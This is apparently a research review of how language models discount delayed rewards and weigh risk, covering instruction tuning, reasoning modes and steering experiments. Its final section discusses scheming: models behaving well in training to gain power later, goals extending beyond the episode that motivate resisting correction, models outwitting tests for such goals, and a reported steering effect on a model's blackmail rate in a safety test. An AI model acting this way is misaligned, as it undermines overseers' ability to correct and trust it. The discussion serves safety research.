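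Base models and assistants are also hard to compare because they usually get different prompts. The assistant gets a chat message, while the base model gets plain text, often with a few answered examples that show the format. If the later reward is the answer in most of the examples, the base model may copy that pattern and look patient. A fairer design would give both models the same plain text, then give the assistant the same question as a chat message. Comparing the two models on plain text would show the effect of training, and comparing the assistant's answers to the two prompts would show the effect of format.

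No recent study seems to have compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version on the same choices between sooner and later rewards. Comparing Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 wouldn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because both models were trained as assistants.

### Human-like discounting from arithmetic alone

Instruction tuning can't be the only source of human-like discounting, since something similar appears in a model trained only on arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with about 10 million parameters on a million equations, such as 0.8 × 1 + 0.8² × 10 = 7.2. This gives the present value of two delayed rewards, with 0.8 as the discount factor. In the main version, the numbers had realistic frequencies, with small amounts much more common than large ones, as in bank payments, and most probabilities close to 0 or 1.

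To test the model, the researchers wrote each choice problem as arithmetic, with an annual discount factor of 0.85. They then fitted a regression on the model's embeddings of the two options and of the difference between them to predict how often people chose each option. The table shows how much of the variation in human choices each method explained.

| Method | First set of choices | Second set of choices |
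|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, realistic numbers | 68% | 96% |
| Arithmetic model, evenly spread numbers | 64% | 96% |
| Arithmetic model, realistic numbers, answers scrambled | 61% | 80% |
| Arithmetic model before training | 11% | 21% |
| Hyperbolic formula fitted to the choices | 53% | 36% |

Training on realistic numbers also distorted the embeddings in a human-like way. Zhu and colleagues reduced the embeddings of the discount factors for delays of 0 to 30 periods to a single dimension, and the values followed a hyperbola, with distant delays closer together than near ones. The version trained on evenly spread numbers showed less of this distortion but predicted human choices about as well, so the hyperbola can't be the main reason for the good predictions. Learning correct answers can't be the main reason either, because most of the predictive power remained when the answers in the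 training equations were scrambled.

The arithmetic model shows that learning to represent numbers can produce a discount curve like the human one, without feedback from people or any text about impatience. A hyperbolic pattern in an assistant's answers is therefore weak evidence that instruction tuning caused it. The result doesn't indicate how patient a model will be, because the arithmetic model makes no choices itself. The researchers supplied the discount factor, and a regression fitted to people's choices determined which option to favour.

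The test may also be flawed. The paper gives 0.99 as the daily equivalent of a yearly discount factor of 0.85, but it should be about 0.9996. At 0.99 a day, a reward would keep less than 3% of its value after a year. If the researchers used this figure for delays stated in days, the inputs would have discounted short delays much more steeply than long ones, building part of the human pattern into the test.

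### What tuning does to choices about risk

Matched comparisons do exist for risk. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave two base models and their instruction-tuned versions a 13-question risk-tolerance test that financial planners use. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. They ran the test with prompts that were neutral, encouraged risk-taking or encouraged caution. They also asked each model to choose between the two lotteries in a series of pairs, and looked for the utility function (a formula for how much each amount of money is worth to the chooser) that best predicted its choices.

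| Model | Neutral | Risk-taking | Cautious | Lottery choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |

Under neutral prompts, the instruction-tuned models were slightly more cautious than their base models, though all four scored in the test's "average" band. Tuning had a larger effect on how much the prompt changed the scores. The gap between scores under the risk-taking and cautious prompts grew from 10 points to 27 in Llama and from 20 to 29 in Qwen. If time preference behaves the same way, the persona in the prompt will affect an assistant's discount rate more than its base model's.

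The tuned models' lottery choices were also easier to predict with a single utility function. We would expect this if a base model mixes the answers of many writers and a tuned model answers as one writer. But a base model that handles the question format poorly would also be hard to predict, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from these figures.

Wang and colleagues conclude that training with human feedback makes models less predictable again. Their evidence is weak, because they compare the instruction-tuned models only with a mathematics model and a small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, and both differ in much more than feedback.

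*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a larger study, found that training a model to be ethical makes it more cautious. The researchers gave 50 models five tests of risk preference, 100 times each. In one test, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so a model indifferent to risk should bet everything. Models with higher safety or ethics ratings tended to take less risk.

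Other differences between the models could have caused that correlation, so Ouyang and colleagues trained five of them further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk appetite by 2% to 8%, and the models stayed more cautious even when prompts told them to enjoy risk. However, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which were among the five, were already assistants, so their results measure the effect of extra training rather than of turning a base model into an assistant.

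*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of the work, did start from a base model. The base version of Mistral 7B mostly described itself as risk-neutral, but after training on all three values it described itself as risk-averse 98% of the time. The first answers may mean little, because a base model has no settled self to describe, but the trained model also invested less in simulated markets. When it read transcripts of company earnings calls and scored how much the firms would invest, its average score was 0.001, down from 0.124 before training. Since these scores are forecasts rather than preferences, the training seems to have produced a general tendency towards cautious answers, of which risk aversion is one part.

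Not every stage of tuning has this effect. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested versions of Olmo 3, an open model, saved after training on example responses, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. The later two stages had no systematic effect on its choices between gambles. They suggest that training on example responses matters most, but they did not check this directly by testing the base model. This fits the result of Ouyang and colleagues, whose training also used examples.

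### Whether caution about risk implies impatience

If instruction tuning makes models more risk-averse, and risk aversion goes with impatience, then tuning should make models less patient. Leng and Nguyen provide evidence for the link between risk aversion and impatience in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025). Using prompts that called for risk-averse or risk-seeking answers, they found a direction in several models' internal states that separated the two. Pushing a model along this direction towards risk aversion raised the discount rate implied by its choices between sooner and later rewards, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate. In contrast, more risk-averse people tend to be more patient.

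A higher implied discount rate need not mean that the model cares less about the future. A risk-averse chooser typically gets less from each extra dollar, so a larger later reward is less of an improvement on a smaller one now. One common formula for this gives an amount x the value

v(x) = 1 − e^(−0.01x)

Suppose a chooser with this formula discounts value at only 5% a year. To give up a reward today, it needs a payment next year worth 5% more by the formula. The table shows that payment and the discount rate a researcher would calculate from the dollar amounts alone.

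| Reward today | Payment needed in a year | Apparent discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10.53 | 5% |
| $100 | $109 | 9% |
| $300 | $609 | 103% |
| $400 | no amount is enough | none |

The chooser's attitude to time is the same in every row. It takes $400 rather than wait for any larger amount because $400 already has 98% of the value that any sum could have. Steering a model towards risk aversion could raise its apparent discount rate in the same way, as could giving more weight to the risk that a later payment never arrives.

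*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct check. The researchers trained four assistants to adopt a character whose stated preferences included the formula above, up to a constant, in 12 different wordings. They also trained the assistants to adopt a risk-seeking character and an unrelated one, who runs a small-town mineral museum. They then tested the models on questions from Perez and colleagues (2022), including a set on "myopic reward", a preference for a smaller reward soon over a larger one later. The table shows how often each model gave the myopic answer.

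| Model | Before this training | Risk-averse character, average | Risk-seeking character | Museum character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 25% | 43% | 4% | 28% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7% | 26% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55% | 68% | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 33% | 72% | 25% | 53% |

The Gemma models behaved as Leng and Nguyen's result predicts. Risk-averse training made them more myopic, risk-seeking training made them less so, and training on the museum character had little effect. In the Qwen models, training on the museum character alone produced about half of the increase, which means that much of the change came from learning a new character, regardless of which one.

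Other results from the same experiment show risk aversion and impatience moving in opposite directions. After the risk-averse training, Qwen3.5 9B's share of risk-averse answers to questions about its attitude to risk fell from 73% to 64% on average, while the model became more myopic. When Dhoot and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.8 27B on worked examples of risk-averse choices, the share of risk-averse choices it made when the odds were in words rose from 19% to 67%, while its myopic answers fell from 33% to 23%.

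The difference may come from the character description, which included statements about being content with enough and preferring modest, reliable pay to the chance of much more. A character like that has little reason to wait for a larger reward, however patient it is. Worked examples of gambles don't suggest this contentment.

We therefore can't infer from the results on risk that ordinary instruction tuning makes models impatient. Training for helpful and harmless answers might instead teach a model to sound like a prudent adviser, who avoids gambles and recommends saving. That would match the pattern in humans, where more cautious people also tend to be more patient.

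Before the training, the larger model in each family was less myopic, which is some evidence that larger models are more patient. The Gemma pair is the better comparison because the two Qwen models also come from different releases. But these figures are percentages of choices, not discount rates, and a larger model may simply be better at recognising that the questions favour the bigger reward.

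Testing with small rewards would help separate impatience from the diminishing value of extra money. With $10 at stake, the risk-averse chooser in the example has an apparent discount rate of 5%, almost the same as its true rate. If tuning raised a base model's discount rate as much for $10 as for $300, the diminishing value of extra money could not explain the change.

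## What reasoning changes

Reasoning lets a model work something out before it answers. Models that reason are far more consistent than models that don't when choosing between gambles with stated odds. The benefit is smaller and sometimes absent in choices between sooner and later rewards, probably because the prompt rarely gives the interest rate needed to compare them.

### Training, mode and prompt

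Studies of reasoning compare different things, and a result from one comparison may not hold in another.

| What researchers compare | What differs | Where |
|---|---|---|
| A reasoning-trained model with another model | The training, and usually the written reasoning too | *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*; Ge and colleagues; the Olmo 3 models in *Sparks of Rationality* |
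| One model with thinking mode on and off | Only the written reasoning | The Qwen3 models in *Sparks of Rationality* and in the investment test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues |
| One model with and without a prompt to think step by step | The instructions, and the text before the answer | The search for switching points by Rios-Sialer and colleagues |

With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B is still a reasoning-trained model, but it has to answer at once. If it chooses equally well in both modes, the written reasoning isn't the cause of how well it chooses, though the training still could be.

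A prompt to reason often produces only a sentence or two, while thinking mode can produce several paragraphs of weighing options and backtracking. The effect of reasoning prompts also varies by model. When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to explain its thinking first, it chose the later reward about twice as often, but a similar prompt made Qwen3-4B reject almost any delayed reward.

### Following an instruction to be future-oriented

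*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* gave 12 models a list of eight choices between two payments. Option B was always 20 cents in four weeks. Option A came in one week and fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the last. The model had to return only the number of the first question at which it would switch to option B. A model that switches at question 2 gives up 19 cents for 20 cents three weeks later, so its discount factor for those three weeks is at least 19/20, or 0.95.

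The researchers repeated the task after telling each model to be "future-oriented" and again after telling it to be "present-oriented". They subtracted the average discount factor in the second condition from the average in the first. They put the largest possible gap at 0.33, between factors of 0.95 and 0.62. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, the two models they class as reasoning models, came close to that gap. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, moved in the opposite direction, discounting more steeply when told to be future-oriented.

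The gap measures how a model responds to an instruction, not how patient it is. A model that switches at question 2 under both prompts is as patient as this test can record, and its gap is zero. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial, so their gaps would be zero however patient they were. A model with a gap of 0.33 is very patient under one prompt and very impatient under the other.

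The answer format also favours models that can reason privately. A patient model switches early in the list, so patience corresponds to a low number. An ordinary model has to turn "future-oriented" into a low number in one step, without going through the eight questions. It could get this backwards, as GPT-4o may have done, and still choose the later payment if it saw each question separately. The study included a prompt to think step by step, but the prompt said not to show the steps, and the task required the models to return only a number. Only a reasoning model can write out its steps under those instructions, because it has a hidden place to write them.

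Two pairs of models, each from a single company, make it more plausible that reasoning training plays a role. DeepSeek-Reasoner responded to the instructions but DeepSeek-Chat did not, and Grok-3-mini responded but Grok-3 did not. Greater size is unlikely to explain the Grok result, since the mini model responded. But reasoning training alone doesn't guarantee a strong response. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B-A22B both have reasoning training and a thinking mode, although the paper counts them among the ordinary models, and neither came near the maximum gap.

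Reasoning also seems to strengthen the effect of other instructions. In *Sparks of Rationality*, telling a model to feel an emotion changed its decisions more reliably when thinking mode was on. In one example, Qwen3-8B was indifferent between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. When the prompt told it to act afraid, it took the $100, after reasoning that a frightened person would want the money immediately.

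### Do these models see themselves as future-oriented?

The 20-cent study also told the models to act as an AI agent or assistant. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini gave patient answers in that role, and the study concluded that models that understand time orientation come to consider themselves future-oriented.

The evidence for this is weak. The prompt asked the models to play a role, and both also gave patient answers when told to play a finance minister, so patient answers in a role don't show that the models believe they are that character. The models may have learned from their training text that people describe AI systems as calculating and unhurried. The DeepSeek chatbot that said it had no preferences of its own had chosen question 7 in one exchange and question 5 in another, and described both as plausible human answers.

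The scale is also too coarse to show whether someone cares much about the future. A discount factor of 0.95 over three weeks compounds to 0.41 over a year. Someone who would want about $240 in a year instead of $100 now would therefore switch at question 2, and so would someone who would accept $101. The longest delay in the test is four weeks, and even its most patient answer is compatible with steep discounting.

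### More orderly choices, except about time

The strongest evidence that thinking mode makes choices more rational comes from tests that mostly don't involve time. *Sparks of Rationality* tested four axioms that together imply a chooser acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

- Completeness requires a definite answer that stays the same when the options swap places.
- Transitivity rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.
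- Continuity requires a single switch as a gamble improves. In one series, the model could take $20 for certain or a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, with p rising from 0 to 100% in steps of five points.
- Independence requires that a preference between two gambles survive when the researcher mixes the same third gamble into both.

Models with thinking enabled satisfied the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. Some of this improvement probably comes from better arithmetic. The prompts for the continuity and independence tests included an instruction to maximize money, so each question had a correct answer. For instance, the gamble above is worth more than $20 on average whenever p is above 50%.

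None of the axioms restricts how a chooser discounts future rewards. One completeness question offered $100 today or $105 tomorrow, but a model could pass by choosing either, as long as it made the same choice when the order of the options was reversed.

The researchers then tested choices about time directly. The later payments were $57 or less in one set of questions and $25, $55 or $85 in another, with delays of up to six months. The prompt told the model to weigh the payoff of waiting against the time. From the answers, the researchers estimated the probability of choosing the later reward as

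P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d × d + b_p × r)

Here d is the extra delay, r is the premium for waiting as a share of the sooner amount, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. A model that discounts should have a negative b_d and a positive b_p. Setting the probability to one half gives the premium at which the model is equally likely to wait or not:

r = −(b₀ + b_d × d) / b_p

Suppose b₀ is −2 and b_p is 10. If b_d is −0.01 per day, the model needs a premium of 23% to wait 30 days and 38% to wait 180 days. If b_d is +0.01 per day, it needs 17% to wait 30 days and only 2% to wait 180 days.

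Qwen3-4B showed the second pattern even with thinking mode on. Most of the other models, including several thinking variants, also lacked the expected structure. Qwen3-8B was the clear exception. Its choices were orderly with thinking mode on or off, although thinking changed the size of the premiums it required.

Reasoning therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for orderly choices about time. Llama 3.1 models, which have no reasoning training, often responded more consistently to the premium per day of waiting than Qwen3-4B and Olmo-3-7B-Think did.

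A positive b_d may not mean that a model prefers to wait. If a model accepts nearly every later offer, the estimate depends on its few refusals, so one or two odd answers can reverse the slope. Each model's acceptance rate would show how serious this problem is.

### Why reasoning helps less with delays

Qwen3-4B handled gambles much better than delays. With thinking mode on, it switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff became larger. Ordinary models' likelihood of choosing the gamble often barely changed with the payoff.

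The likely reason is that a gamble's description includes everything needed to calculate its average payoff. A 40% chance of $100 is worth $40 on average, so a model that decides by average payoff would choose it over a certain $30. Calculating the present value of a delayed payment requires a discount rate, which the prompt usually doesn't include.

A reasoning trace from Qwen3-8B shows the difficulty. The choice was again $100 today or $105 tomorrow. The model rejected an interest rate of 5% a day as unrealistic and tried 0.05%, at which $100 would grow to only $100.05 by the next day. (It equated this with 6% a year, but it compounds to about 20%.) It correctly concluded that waiting was better, but then noted that the question gave no interest rate, alternated between the options, and finally answered that it was indifferent. The missing rate shouldn't have mattered, because any realistic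 rate favours the $105.

If this explanation is right, reasoning should help much more when the prompt states both an interest rate and a goal. Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same offers with and without a savings rate. If reasoning helped only when the rate was present, that would mean it had made the models better at finance without making their time preferences more stable.

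### Asking Qwen3 to think step by step

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used prompts rather than thinking mode to study written reasoning. They searched for switching points on Kirby's 27 items, first with the model answering directly and then with a request to reason step by step. The search stops at 20 times the immediate amount. The table shows how many of the 27 searches found a switching point.

| Model and persona | Direct answer | Step by step |
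|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, default | 26 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user in treatment | 24 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, default | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user in treatment | 9 | 13 |

The smaller model lost most of its switching points because its reasoning nearly always favoured the immediate money. On one item, it chose $31 today over $85 in a week, and its reasoning listed liquidity, possible inflation and missed opportunities. It still chose the $31 when the later payment was $620. Inflation would justify that choice only if prices rose twentyfold in a week. Under hyperbolic discounting, the choice implies a k above 2.7 per day, which means a reward would lose half its value in less than nine hours.

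The same model looks patient on the questionnaire, where its k of 0.0025 implies that it would readily accept $85 in a week. The step-by-step prompt explains only part of the difference, because the search gave a median k of 0.018 even when the model answered directly. With the prompt, the median rose to 0.037. This figure understates how impatient the answers were, because it covers only the ten items with a switching point and leaves out those on which the model refused even the largest sum.

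The rise from 8 to 12 means that the larger model's choices depended on the amount slightly more often. It doesn't show whether the model became more or less patient, since a search can also fail because a model waits even when the later payment is no larger.

Qwen3-8B did sometimes choose to wait for no extra money. With the heroin persona and the step-by-step prompt, it preferred $54 in 117 days to $54 today because the delay might help with impulse control. It chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote about building better habits and staying focused on recovery. Without written reasoning, the persona had made the model less patient on the questionnaire, in line with Kirby's real patients. Written reasoning reversed that effect, perhaps because the model drew on advice about recovery.

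### Answers that contradict the reasoning

The written reasoning didn't always determine the answer. Offered $14 today or $280 in 19 days, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer the $14 today, explained why, and then chose to wait. On another item, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later amount was $925. It gave almost the same explanation both times, with reasons only for taking the money today. Both examples used the heroin persona.

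This also casts doubt on some of the switching points. The search works only if a model refuses every amount below some threshold and accepts every amount above it. If its answers flip back and forth, the search still ends at one of the flips, and a different starting range might lead to another. A switch between $924 and $925 with no change in the reasoning could easily be such a flip. Testing several amounts on each side of the reported point would show whether the threshold is real.

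Qwen3-4B's published explanations begin with the choice, typically "I would prefer" followed by the immediate amount. The reasons come afterwards, so they can't have led to the choice. A fairer test of step-by-step reasoning would require the model to compare the amounts and the delay before naming an option.

Thinking mode doesn't entirely stop models from giving answers that their stated reasoning doesn't support. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-8B had to choose between $20 and $30 with no delay. It reasoned that an AI has no preferences and can't receive money, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent". It then chose the $30, which was sensible but didn't follow from its reasoning. Because a model's explanation may be unrelated to its answer, a researcher who wants to know why a model chooses to wait needs to vary the choices and see what changes the answer.

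### Thinking mode in the investment test

In the investment test, thinking mode made almost no difference to Qwen3-4B's choices when the prompt gave no deadline. The model chose the later payment 97% of the time with the mode on and 99% with it off. Both figures are near the maximum, so a moderate change in patience wouldn't show.

Still, the result contrasts sharply with the $620 refusal, possibly because the investment test offers no immediate money. The step-by-step answers repeatedly mentioned the advantages of having cash today, which don't apply when the earlier payment is six months away. Adding 30 days to both payments in the Kirby items would test this explanation. If Qwen3-4B then accepted the $620, its earlier refusals would look like an extreme form of present bias or a stock response to the word "today". If it still refused, the difference would have to come from something else,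 such as the size of the rewards or the type of reasoning.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also compared modes and training using prompts that did give a deadline. They tested the original Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the later 4-billion-parameter versions that either always or never reason before answering.

The researchers report that the original models and the version that always thinks changed their choices gradually as the deadline moved, but still often chose money that would arrive too late. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which never thinks, often chose by an option's position. The lack of written reasoning can't fully explain this, because the original Qwen3-4B responded gradually even with thinking mode off. The later version's separate training is a better explanation.

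This result fits less well with the idea that reasoning helps whenever a question has a correct answer. Comparing two dates requires no discount rate, and a model that writes out its reasoning should be able to do it. Small models may fail because they don't treat the horizon as a cutoff. If so, longer reasoning would only build on the same misreading.

### Mathematical training as a possible cause

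Research on gambles offers a more specific hypothesis about what reasoning training changes. Ge and colleagues gave 20 models three basic choices, including one between $3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of $5,000, which is worth $4,000 on average. They varied the order of the options, whether the sums were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice.

The models fell into two groups. Among the leading commercial models, the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser that always takes the higher average payoff, compared with below 0.5 for the conversational models. The reasoning models were also much less sensitive to order and wording. A cautious person might well take the sure $3,500, so that choice isn't a mistake in itself, but it is a mistake to change the choice when the options swap places.

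Comparisons between pairs of related open models suggest that mathematical training caused the difference. The table shows the correlation between each model's choices and the predictions of a four-parameter risky-choice formula fitted to that model's answers.

| Conversational model | Correlation | Reasoning or mathematics model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.64 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.00 |
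| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.57 | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.99 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.73 | Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.00 |

The version of Olmo-3-7B-Think saved after training on example responses, before preference training or reinforcement learning, already had a correlation of 1.00. This suggests that a model can learn to choose between gambles in an orderly way by imitating worked reasoning, without rewards for correct answers.

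However, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct started from that same early version of the Think model and was then trained further on ordinary assistant responses. Although it had already learned from the reasoning examples, its correlation was 0.80 after this further training and 0.73 in the final model. The further training may have overwritten what the model had learned, or the model may still be able to do the calculation but no longer write it out before answering. Comparing the pairs can't show which explanation is right, because the models in the right-hand column differ from their partners in both their training and how they answer.

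Asking models to explain their choices worked less well than reasoning training. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to the higher average payoff, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. The prompt asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and then justify its choice.

If mathematical training has the same effect on choices about time, reasoning-trained models should calculate a rate of return, compare it with a market interest rate and make the same choice whichever option comes first. They would look patient on Kirby's questionnaire, because waiting pays far more than a bank would on most of its items. The ten-year answers that Erdem and Ashok collected fit this prediction, but four of their seven models were not reasoning-trained, so the compound interest in the median answer may not come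 from reasoning training.

Olmo-3-7B-Think's choices are direct evidence that consistency about risk doesn't simply transfer to decisions about time. The formula predicted the model's choices between gambles almost perfectly, but *Sparks of Rationality* found that its choices between sooner and later rewards were often irregular.

Another result from Ge and colleagues suggests why. In some questions, they replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes, so the model had to estimate the odds itself. Nearly all the open reasoning models then chose the option with the higher average payoff much less often, while the leading commercial reasoning models changed much less. Mathematical training may therefore help smaller models mainly when the prompt supplies every number, and questions about time usually omit the discount rate. The stronger models might also handle that omission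 better.

### Thinking mode in newer models

A test of newer models suggests that thinking mode can make less difference when the underlying model is better. *Late but Valuable* (2026) compares thinking and fast modes in Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It measures regret, or how far a decision falls short of the best one available. In Haiku, average regret fell from 0.268 in fast mode to 0.057 with thinking, a drop of 79%. In Sonnet, it fell from 0.062 to 0.047, or 24%. Sonnet did about as well without thinking as Haiku did with it, although the two models faced different sets of decisions.

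The test measures how well a model uses limited time, not its time preference. Most of Haiku's regret in fast mode, 0.189 of the 0.268, came from asking to continue when it should have accepted. Thinking reduced that part to 0.043, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the improvement. Some of the improvement came from recognizing that no time was left. The figures exclude the time spent thinking, which matters when an answer is useless after a deadline.

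These decisions, like the gambles with a stated goal, had a best answer, so the results don't show how thinking would affect Haiku's or Sonnet's choice between $100 now and $130 in five years. They do suggest caution about applying results from Qwen3-4B to current commercial models. A small model may need written reasoning for comparisons that a stronger model makes without it. The difference between the small model's choices with and without reasoning would then reflect its limits more than reasoning's effect on time preference.

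## Whether these trends predict longer goal horizons

Safety researchers care more about what an AI agent will act to bring about, and when, than about how a model ranks two payments. An agent with aims years away has a reason to resist correction, since a corrected version of it might not pursue them, while an agent whose aims end with its current task has little reason to resist afterwards. Growing patience about money is only weak evidence of more distant aims, so a simple questionnaire about payments would be an unreliable early warning. The main problem is that a discount rate describes how much a chooser marks down distant outcomes, but doesn't identify which outcomes the chooser cares about.

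### Three kinds of horizon

People use "long-horizon" for three properties of an AI system: a low discount rate, the ability to complete long tasks, and goals far in the future. Task length is how much work a model can complete without help, which evaluators usually express as the time a skilled person would need. Goal horizon is the time between an agent's actions and the outcomes they are meant to bring about.

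Suppose a coding agent can complete a program rewrite that would take an engineer two months, and has no preference about what happens to the program once the tests pass. It handles long tasks, but its goal horizon ends with the job, which may take it a single afternoon. If asked to choose between money now and modestly more in ten years, it might still choose to wait.

A much weaker agent could still have a goal horizon of decades. It might act, however clumsily, to keep a certain company in business until 2050, even if it fails at any job that would take a person more than ten minutes and takes $31 today over $85 next week because it has little use for money.

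### Goals that outlast the episode

The important question for safety is whether a model's goals extend beyond the episode, the period whose outcomes training rewards. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether a model might behave well during training only to gain power later. That strategy makes sense only if the model has such a beyond-episode goal.

Carlsmith defines an episode by which consequences of a model's actions can affect its training. Suppose the training algorithm adjusts a model's weights according to what happens in the ten minutes after the model acts. Later events can't influence the adjustment, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about them. The episode is ten minutes long, even if the training run lasts six months.

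Developers may use "episode" for some other unit, such as one game of chess or one conversation, and training can reward behaviour across several such units. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which an agent chose each day between taking one point for itself and giving ten points to the next day's agent. Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method learned to take the point. Agents trained with Q-learning, another common method, sometimes learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm was set to ignore rewards from later days.

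Carlsmith gives several reasons why a model might develop a beyond-episode goal:

- Goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that has five minutes for each mathematics problem may learn to want the problem solved, and that goal doesn't expire after five minutes.
- A model in training may measure time in words produced or simulated steps. A limit of 100 clicks doesn't translate into a limit in days once the model acts in the real world.
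- A model may start with a tangle of impulses and later work out what it "really" wants. Some people have adopted goals on a scale of trillions of years this way, although evolution has run for only a few billion.
- Training could favour a long-term goal indirectly. A model that understands its training may aim for high scores so that the training leaves its goal unchanged, and the high scores would then reinforce the goal.

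Carlsmith doubts that the human example says much about what to expect from AI, since many reflective people still choose short-term goals.

There are also reasons to expect training to remove such goals. A model that has them spends effort on outcomes that earn no reward, and sometimes it earns less reward as a result. In Carlsmith's example, a model spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, and gets a low score. Developers can also look for these goals. If they suspect a model wants gold coins over all time, they can offer it fewer coins now in exchange for more after the episode, and train it to refuse.

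With that offer, the model chooses between sooner and later rewards that it may actually want, unlike the hypothetical dollars in a questionnaire. But the offer measures patience only while the model doesn't understand that it is in training. A model that does understand might take the coins now because it cares about the later ones, and the developers then couldn't infer its patience from its choice.

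### The discount factor used in training

The discount factor in reinforcement learning is easy to mistake for a preference of the trained model. The algorithm uses it, usually written γ (gamma), to add up the rewards that follow an action:

total = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁ is the reward one step later. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later contributes about 37% of its value. Tannira and Bettencourt describe agents trained this way as impatient by design. They also note that γ can represent the risk at each step that the task ends before the next one, which is 1% when γ = 0.99.

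Unlike a learned preference, the discount factor γ is part of the training algorithm and has no role when the finished model runs. It also counts steps rather than days, and a step can take a second or, if a user is slow to reply, a week. It applies only to rewards within the episode, so even with γ = 1, which discounts nothing, training gives no weight to anything that happens after the last reward.

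If the discount factor γ is low, rewards that arrive many steps later barely strengthen the actions that led to them, so the model may never learn to finish long tasks. But γ doesn't determine how far ahead the model's goals extend. A model trained with a low γ could still learn to want coins over all time, and one trained with γ = 1 could care only about its current task.

### The argument from patience to distant goals

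To get from the results on time preference to the goals of future agents, an argument needs four premises:

1. Choices about money reveal how a model weighs the future.
2. The same weighting applies to other outcomes and guides the model's actions.
3. Low discounting makes outcomes beyond the episode matter to the model.
4. The trend towards patience will continue as models improve.

### Do money choices reflect a general view of the future?

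The best evidence that these trends predict longer goal horizons comes from the internal state of Qwen3-32B. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk used 400 questions that each had a short-term and a long-term answer. For a question about planning a project, the short-term answer was what the team could deliver in 30 days, and the long-term answer was the position it wanted in ten years. The researchers recorded the model's internal state as it processed each answer, then subtracted the short-term average from the long-term average. This gave them a direction they could add to the model's internal state, or subtract from it, while it wrote new answers.

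They then asked the model whether the user should take a sum now or between one and 100 times as much later, with delays from one hour to ten years. The direction substantially changed the model's answers, although they hadn't used choices of this kind to find it. The table shows the results at one of the model's 64 layers.

| Steering | Chose the later payment | Average multiple needed to wait |
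|---|---|---|
| Strongly short-term | 36% | 8.3 |
| None | 55% | 2.7 |
| Strongly long-term | 80% | 1.1 |

At a delay of ten years, the multiple was more than 56 times as high under short-term steering as under long-term steering. The true gap may be larger, because under short-term steering the model refused even the largest offer. Steering in a random direction at the same strength had much smaller effects, with no consistent pattern.

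Steering along the same direction also affected planning on TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning multi-day trips. Moderate long-term steering raised the share of commonsense checks that the plans passed, and short-term steering lowered it. Very strong long-term steering also lowered it, probably because it disrupted the model's writing in general.

These results suggest that patience about money is more than a memorised rule for comparing interest rates. If it were only that, a direction found in answers to questions such as the one about planning a project shouldn't have changed it so much.

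However, the direction may represent more than time. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that the long-term answers in the training set also tend to be more abstract and preventive, and the short-term ones more urgent and practical. Steering towards urgency could lead the model to recommend quick money and write careless itineraries without changing how it values the future. The strongest steering was also a large disturbance, about one-third to two-thirds the size of the model's normal internal state.

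A random direction is also a weak comparison. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that the UK AI Security Institute steered GLM-5, an open model, with directions taken from unrelated contrasts such as the placement of books. These changed the model's blackmail rate in a safety test as much as directions designed to suppress its awareness of being tested did. Mráz and Shenk's result would be stronger if directions from equally meaningful but unrelated contrasts did not change the money choices.

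Even a pure time direction would show only that the model distinguishes short-term from long-term answers, and that researchers can steer it towards either. A better test of the premise would check, without steering, whether the model's position along this direction predicts both its money choices and its choices about other outcomes.

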